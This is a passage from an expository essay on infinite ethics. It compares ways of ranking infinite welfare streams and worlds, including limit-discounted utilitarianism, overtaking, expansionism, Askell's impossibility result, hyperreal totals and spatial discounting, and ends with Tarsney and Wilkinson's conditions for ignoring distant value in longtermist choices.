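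This argument assumes, without enough support, that what is true of the decision-maker is also true of the world. The state in a Markov decision problem must include everything that affects future rewards, such as the size of the population and its stock of capital, not just the condition of one brain. Even if the world has finitely many possible states in each century, it can have infinitely many across all centuries.

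Although LDU is restricted to stationary policies, it can compare any two policies that use a limited memory. If an agent follows a five-step routine or bases its choices on the last ten rewards, we can treat the contents of its memory as part of the state, and its policy is then stationary in a larger but still finite problem. A limited memory is not enough to produce the factorial-block stream, because the agent has to keep track of ever larger dates.

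LDU cannot compare some policies that depend on the date, but this also does not matter to an agent who can choose freely in a finite problem. By Blackwell's theorem, some stationary policy is at least as good under LDU as every other policy, including those that LDU cannot compare with one another. If that policy is unavailable, the agent may have to choose between streams that LDU does not rank, as a voter might when two governments have each committed to a timetable that runs forever.

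West worried about learning. We may discover, for example, that insects are more conscious than we thought, which would change the value we assign to many states. The commenter suggested a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision problem, in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state. This deals with learning but undermines the argument from finiteness, because an agent who estimates a probability by counting successes and failures can have infinitely many pairs of counts. Blackwell's existence proof does not cover problems with infinitely many states, which may have no 1-optimal policy.

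Growth is a further difficulty. A finite problem has a highest possible reward, but in many growth models welfare can rise forever. Suppose two plans alternate between good and bad years while the good years improve by 4 per cent a year, so that the differences between the plans are

1, −1.04, 1.04², −1.04³, ....

For any δ above about 0.962, the discounted differences also alternate in sign and grow in size, so they have no sum, finite or infinite. The limit used in LDU is therefore undefined.

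Even being able to compare every option is not enough in a growing economy. In the earlier example of endless postponement, LDU correctly ranks any two waiting times by their totals, but the planner still cannot use these rankings to decide when to stop waiting.

### Comparing streams by computer

West hoped that LDU, or something equally intuitive, would compare any two *computable* streams, meaning streams whose entries a program can calculate one by one. Jonsson and Voorneveld's example shows that LDU does not. A short program can calculate both the factorial-block stream and its postponement with a compensation of 0.9, but LDU does not rank them.

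Another commenter claimed more broadly that no algorithm can choose between all pairs of computable streams while respecting even weak Pareto. The proposed proof defines a stream whose entries depend on how the algorithm compares it with a constant stream of ½. If the algorithm chooses the defined stream, every entry in it is 0, and otherwise every entry is 1, so the algorithm always chooses the worse stream. West objected that the same argument would seem to prove that nobody can put ordinary fractions in order. He later reported that someone on a mathematics forum had rejected the argument but had given a different proof that no computable ordering of infinite sequences of whole numbers respects Pareto.

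These are only claims from a forum thread, but a related result is easy to prove if the algorithm receives the streams as programs. For any computer program, let h be the stream whose entry at date t is 1 if the program stops at exactly step t and 0 otherwise. Running the program for t steps is enough to calculate that entry. If the program ever stops, h is better than a stream of zeros by Strong Pareto, and if it never stops, h is a stream of zeros. The stream of zeros is therefore at least as good as h exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. This obstacle affects every criterion that satisfies Strong Pareto, so it gives no reason to prefer overtaking or any other such criterion to LDU.

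## Value spread over people and places in ethics

Overtaking, long-run averages and limit-discounted utilitarianism (LDU) all take the entries of a stream in a fixed order. Time provides that order for generations. But many moral philosophers think value belongs to people, or to regions of an endless universe, and neither has a natural order.

Suppose infinitely many people in a world have a welfare of 1 and infinitely many others have 0. We can list them alternately, as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), or put two people with 0 after each person with 1, as (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...). Both lists can include everybody, because neither group runs out. The long-run average is ½ on the first list and ⅓ on the second.

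In a second world, each of the same people has 0.4. On the alternating list, the unequal world's running total minus the equal world's is 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0, ..., which grows without limit. On the other list, the difference is 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4, 0, −0.4, ..., which falls without limit. Overtaking, long-run averages and LDU therefore all rank the unequal world higher on the alternating list and the equal world higher on the other, even though each person's life is the same on both lists.

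Even a finite total can depend on the order in which the values are added. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, give the series ½ − ⅓ + ¼ − ⅕ + ..., which adds up to about 0.307. If we take the positive terms in ever longer batches, with one negative term after each batch, the same numbers add up to infinity. Calling one world better whenever some order puts it ahead would not help, because another order may put the other world ahead.

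### How philosophers reached the problem

The philosophical work began with ordered lists. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell, 2018) recounts Krister Segerberg's 1976 example of a firm that lasts forever and whose only goal is profit. One of the firm's policies earns 1 a year and another earns 1,000,000. Both totals are infinite, but Segerberg remarked that one need not be "an ideal board member" to see which policy is better. In 1991 Mark Nelson compared an act that produces one unit of utility every minute with an act that produces two. He concluded that utilitarians have no basis for choosing between them, since both produce the same infinite quantity.

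Peter Vallentyne replied in 1993 with a rule that compares running totals. The core idea of the rule, as given in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Infinity in ethics* (2001), is the same test as the overtaking criterion of 1965. *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne* (1995) compares the rule to a race in which Achilles and the tortoise run laps forever. If Achilles passes the tortoise and stays ahead, we can call him the winner although the race never ends. Landesman adds that the rule does not help someone whose options keep getting better without limit, which was also the difficulty with Gale's cake.

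According to Landesman, Vallentyne found his rule independently of the economists. He knew their work by the time he published it, however, since the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1993 paper cites many earlier economists and philosophers. The encyclopedia also says that economists discovered the puzzle first and philosophers then discovered it twice. Lauwers and Vallentyne trace the discovery to Ramsey and credit Segerberg and Nelson with finding the problem again. Landesman's review, however, calls Nelson the first to look into the ethics of infinity, which overlooks both Segerberg and Ramsey.

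In 1995 Luc Van Liedekerke used the alternating stream to show that indifference to every rearrangement contradicts Strong Pareto. Yew-Kwang Ng replied that utilitarians should keep Strong Pareto and require indifference only to finite rearrangements, a condition called finite anonymity. Lauwers objected that finite anonymity is too weak a form of equal treatment. He described a rule that satisfies it but values a stream at the limit of its even-numbered entries. The rule ranks (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (5, 1, 5, 1, ...) as equal because it ignores every odd-numbered entry. The example is less damaging if one also accepts Strong Pareto, which rules out this tie.

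Van Liedekerke and Lauwers instead gave up Strong Pareto in 1997. They proposed a generalised long-run average and argued that Strong Pareto is too demanding because it requires that, when we look at an infinite crowd, "we still see the face of every single person". Askell replies that a theory should not ignore a very large gain to a very large finite group.

### Rules for people without an order

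Also in 1997, Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan worked out rules that do not depend on the order of counting. They use *location* for whatever carries value, such as a person, a time or a place. Their starting point, the *Basic Idea*, implies that one world is better than another if it has more value at every location.

A stronger principle, which they call SBI1, can rank world u above world v even when u is worse at some locations. It says that u is better if any finite set of locations can be enlarged to a finite set on which u's total value exceeds v's by at least some fixed positive amount, and the difference stays at least that large however many more locations we add.

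Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that a much simpler test is equivalent. The test separately adds up all that locations gain and all that they lose from having u instead of v.

- If both totals are finite, u is better if the gains are larger and worse if the losses are larger.
- If only the gains are infinite, u is better.
- If only the losses are infinite, u is worse.
- If both are infinite, the test gives no ranking.

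SBI1 does not cover exact ties, so Lauwers and Vallentyne add their principle that gains and losses with the same finite total cancel. This makes (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, ...) as good as (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), since one person loses 1 and the others gain ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1. They show that the resulting rule applies the catching-up criterion in every possible order and gives a ranking only if all the orders agree.

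The rule is also very close to Asheim and colleagues' time-invariant overtaking. The two can differ only when total gains and total losses are finite and equal.

Many comparisons involve infinite gains and infinite losses, including the one between the unequal world and 0.4 for everyone. In such cases, the proportion of people who gain depends on the order in which we list them. If 99 people in every 100 gain 1 and the other loses 1, we can list the same people so that 99 in every 100 lose. Without a fixed order, then, the proportion is no reason for the rule to favour the change.

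Lauwers and Vallentyne think that such worlds are incomparable, and they argue for this using transfers. Suppose u is better than v, although infinitely many people gain 1 and infinitely many lose 1 in going from v to u. We could pair each gainer with a loser and transfer the gains to cancel those losses, leaving infinitely many other losers unpaired. Lauwers and Vallentyne propose that transfers should leave u better than v if they never turn a gainer into a loser or a loser into a gainer. But after these transfers some people have lost and nobody has gained, so u is now worse by Strong Pareto. A critic could reject the assumption about transfers when there are infinitely many, and Lauwers and Vallentyne say they do not try to defend it in full.

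### Rules for places and times

Vallentyne and Kagan's approach ranks more pairs of worlds when locations have a natural structure. It compares growing regions instead of arbitrary finite sets. World u is better than world v if we can enlarge any bounded region until u leads by at least some fixed positive amount, and u keeps at least that lead as the region grows further. When time has a first date, the regions that matter are the opening stretches of the two streams, so u is better if its running total eventually stays ahead of v's by at least a fixed positive margin.

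This is not quite the overtaking criterion, which requires no margin:

| Streams compared | Rule for unordered locations | Rule for time | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) | first better | first better | first better |
| (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, ...) | unranked | first better | first better |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | unranked | unranked | first better |
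| (½, ¼, ⅛, ...) and (0, ½, ¼, ...) | equal, with the 2004 addition | unranked | first better |

The margin has a precedent in growth theory, where a plan is weakly maximal in Brock's sense exactly when no other feasible plan is better by the rule for time.

Comparisons need a further restriction when time has no beginning or a line of places extends forever in both directions. Suppose every place to the right of some point gains 2 and every place to the left loses 1. A region that grows more than twice as fast to the left as to the right eventually has a net loss, while one that grows mostly to the right eventually has a net gain. If regions must grow equally in both directions, the result is eventually a net gain from any starting point.

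Equal growth does not always produce a ranking. If the places on the right gain only 1, the two worlds' totals stay almost equal within a growing region centred on the boundary, but moving the region's centre to the right or left makes the difference permanently positive or negative. Unless some place is the centre of the universe, it is sensible to leave the two worlds unranked.

Philosophers call this approach *expansionism*. Arntzenius also develops rules of this kind in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014), and Hayden Wilkinson defended a version in 2021 in which value belongs to positions in space-time. These views can rank worlds with infinite gains and losses. If people with 1 and people with 0 alternate along a line, the total in a large region is higher than if everyone had 0.4, so the unequal world is better. But if the same people move so that two with 0 live beside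 each one with 1, the world where everyone has 0.4 is better.

### The sphere of suffering

James Cain showed in 1995 that a ranking can reverse depending on whether value is compared person by person or time by time. In his example, infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places throughout an infinite universe, with finitely many in any finite volume. One action creates a sphere a foot across, whose diameter grows by a foot a year. Everyone inside suffers and everyone outside is happy, both at constant levels. The other action creates a sphere of happiness that grows in the same way in a world of suffering.

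At every date, the sphere of suffering contains only finitely many people, while infinitely many outside it are happy, so comparing date by date favours creating it. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone. Somebody 100 feet from the centre, for example, has 199 happy years and then suffers forever. Every life is therefore infinitely bad, and comparing person by person favours the sphere of happiness, which is better for everybody.

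The two verdicts conflict, and each rests on a Pareto condition, one applied to times and the other to persons, so no ranking can satisfy both conditions. Larry Temkin, whom Askell quotes, favors the condition on persons when the same people exist in both outcomes; it is hard to see what the happiness at each date is worth if everyone's life is dreadful.

An expansionist has to choose how quickly regions grow in space compared with time. Suppose people are evenly spread, and each region is a ball around the sphere's centre over a period that starts when the sphere appears. If the ball's radius is one foot for every two years of the period, about three quarters of the experience in a large region is happy. If it is one foot for every four years, about five eighths is suffering. So whether creating the sphere of suffering is good or bad depends on this ratio.

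The conflict also arises without immortality, as in a case from Askell. Under plan A, every generation consists of three people with a welfare of 1 each. Under plan B, the same people live one per generation, with a welfare of 2 each. Total welfare per generation is (3, 3, 3, ...) under plan A and (2, 2, 2, ...) under plan B, so every criterion that satisfies Strong Pareto over generations ranks plan A higher. Yet every person is twice as well off under plan B. Expansionism gives the same wrong ranking if plan B spreads the people more thinly through space instead of time.

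Economists can exclude this case by assuming that the population never changes size. But Askell found no discussion in their work of whether two streams contain the same people, so she considers the framework badly underspecified.

West's claim that economists had got much further than philosophers is right for streams in time. Economists had overtaking eleven years before Segerberg's paper, they had Diamond's impossibility theorem thirty years before Van Liedekerke's paper, and Askell relies on several of their later theorems. The claim is much weaker for value that belongs to people, because Vallentyne and Kagan's rule for unordered locations came about a decade before Asheim and colleagues published their near-equivalent, and a philosopher showed that comparing value across persons and across times can give opposite answers.

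### Pareto over persons

Counting by persons creates a further conflict between caring about each person and treating people as interchangeable. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero illustrated it in 2000 with an infinite football team whose players have talents ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Training raises every player's talent by 1, but the team has the same set of talents as before, and Hamkins and Montero conclude that it is no better.

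Lauwers and Vallentyne first ask whether value belongs to players or to positions. If each player moves after the training to the position of someone who used to be one unit better, the talent at every position is unchanged, and they agree that the team has not improved. They then suppose that everyone stays in place, and argue as follows:

1. Take a team whose players all have talent 0, and raise one player to 1. The totals are finite, and the team is better.
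2. Raise everyone else to 1. The team is at least as good as it was after step 1, which Hamkins and Montero accept.
3. A team of 1s is therefore better than a team of 0s.
4. By additivity, adding the original talents to both sides preserves the ranking, so the trained team is better than the untrained one.

Hamkins and Montero could still reject additivity for infinite teams, and Lauwers and Vallentyne acknowledge that their choice is controversial. But under this argument, rejecting Pareto means giving up more than it first appears, because additivity lets us ignore everything two worlds have in common.

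Askell keeps Pareto over persons and replaces indifference to rearrangement with a condition that is much harder to deny. She assumes that if two pairs of worlds differ only in which people occupy which lives, both pairs have the same ranking. She also assumes that any such exchange of people is possible. These assumptions require only that a comparison not depend on who the people are, and do not imply that two worlds are equally good when people swap welfare levels.

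Together with transitivity, this is enough to make a great many worlds incomparable. The alternating streams show how, if we now read the entries as six of infinitely many people:

| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... |
| w₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... |
| w₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |

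From w₁ to w₂, infinitely many people go from 1 to 0 and infinitely many go from 0 to 1. The same is true from w₃ to w₄, so exchanging people turns one pair into the other. If w₁ were at least as good as w₂, then w₃ would be at least as good as w₄. But w₂ is better than w₃, because person 2 has more and nobody has less, and w₄ is better than w₁ for the same reason. Together, these rankings would make w₁ better than itself, which is impossible. Exchanging the roles of odd- and even-numbered people shows that w₂ is not at least as good as w₁ either.

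Under Askell's assumptions no complete ranking exists, which is a stronger result than the theorems about complete rankings that nobody can describe. Considering where people live does not help, since the people who exchange lives also exchange places. Expansionist rankings therefore have to violate Pareto over persons, as the case of the thinly spread population illustrates.

Askell extends the result to worlds with different or partly overlapping populations. She finds every response unattractive, including accepting that some worlds are incomparable, which creates puzzles about what anyone is permitted to do. Someone who thinks a person could not have lived a very different life has a reason to reject the exchange of people, but would have to defend that view for a vast number of pairs.

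### Infinite totals and discounting

Bostrom has also proposed using hyperreal numbers, which are meant to avoid incomparability by giving every world a total. If ω stands for the infinite length of the list, (1, 1, 1, ...) adds up to ω, and a million extra units raise the total to ω + 1,000,000.

When people have no natural order, the total depends on how we list them. The unequal world from the start of this section adds up to about ω/2 on the alternating list and about ω/3 on the other. The equal world adds up to 0.4ω on both, so the unequal world ranks higher on the alternating list and lower on the other, as it did under overtaking.

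Lauwers and Vallentyne describe a complete ranking based on the same mathematics. It respects additivity and Strong Pareto, but it depends on an arbitrary numbering of the locations and on the choice of an ultrafilter. Askell's theorem implies that such a ranking must treat some pairs of worlds differently even though the pairs differ only in the identities of the people.

In John Conway's surreal numbers, a still larger system, ω and ω + 1 are also distinct. But rules for adding and comparing infinite numbers do not determine which number is the total value of an unordered collection of lives.

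Discounting gives a finite total that is the same in whatever order we add it up, provided the weights belong to places and dates and shrink fast enough, and the value in each region is bounded. West concluded from the economists' impossibility theorems that discounting is a reasonable position, although philosophers tend to treat it as ridiculous. Every rival also gives up completeness, Pareto or indifference to who gets which value.

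Discounting has greater drawbacks in an infinite universe than in an endless future. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that discounting time alone leaves an infinite total if infinitely many people are alive at once, so distance in space may need a discount rate as well. A rate that halved the weight of welfare every thousand light years would make no practical difference on Earth. But distance must be measured from some centre, and observers in two distant galaxies who each used their own centre would rank the same worlds differently. Discounting by distance also violates finite anonymity. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider these drawbacks more serious than those of the incomplete rules.

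### When the rest of the world can be ignored

In *Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002), Tim Mulgan considered Vallentyne and Kagan's proposal and concluded that utilitarians should bypass the debate. Tarsney and Wilkinson give conditions under which utilitarians can do so. They discuss longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. The most straightforward defence of longtermism adds up value across everyone who might live, so it seems to fail if that total is infinite.

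Their first principle, shared by almost every proposal for infinite worlds, is to sum the differences between two outcomes whenever the order of summing does not affect the result. It counts zero where people do not exist. If two outcomes differ at only finitely many locations, we can compare the totals at those locations and ignore the rest of the universe.

They extend the principle to probabilities because the outcomes of real choices are uncertain. They multiply each level of value at each location by the change in its probability between the options, then add up the results. A location does not affect the total if the probability of each level there is the same under both options, even if the choice affects what happens there. For example, one option might give distant people good lives if a fair coin lands heads, and the other if it lands tails. Each person has a 50 per cent chance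 of a good life either way, so these people do not affect the comparison.

Tarsney and Wilkinson think this covers most of what we know about our situation. The effects of our actions can't travel faster than light, and the universe is heading for a state in which life as we know it is impossible, so our influence probably reaches only a finite region before then. Random fluctuations might keep producing conscious minds forever after that. Present choices might change which minds appear, but we have no evidence about how, so each possible mind has the same chance of appearing under every option.

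But there are exceptions, which matter most for choices about humanity's long-term future. Our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinitely many computations in a finite time. If there is any chance of either, reducing the risk of extinction changes the prospects of infinitely many possible people.

Some of these cases are easy to judge, such as raising the probability of an infinite population of good lives from 50 to 51 per cent, which is an improvement. That improvement outweighs every finite consideration under any theory of this kind. Bostrom lists such "fanaticism" among the severe side effects of attempts to repair theories that add up value.

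Other cases have no clear answer. The new population might contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Or a choice might affect whether welfare levels in that population alternate between 2 and 6 or between 3 and 4, so that infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. Expansionist views may be able to rank such options based on where people live. If they cannot, Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that widespread incomparability would be a good reason to give up the additive theory, though they hope this will not be necessary.

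Choices could also affect infinitely many prospects without causing anything far away. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should consider what her decision indicates about the decisions of people exactly like her elsewhere, and an infinite universe may contain infinitely many such people.

The last exception can arise even in a finite world. If the value of the future is finite but could be arbitrarily large or small, its expected value may not exist. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities that have this result. We would then never be able to rank one real option above another by expected value alone, even if everything we could affect lay within a finite region.
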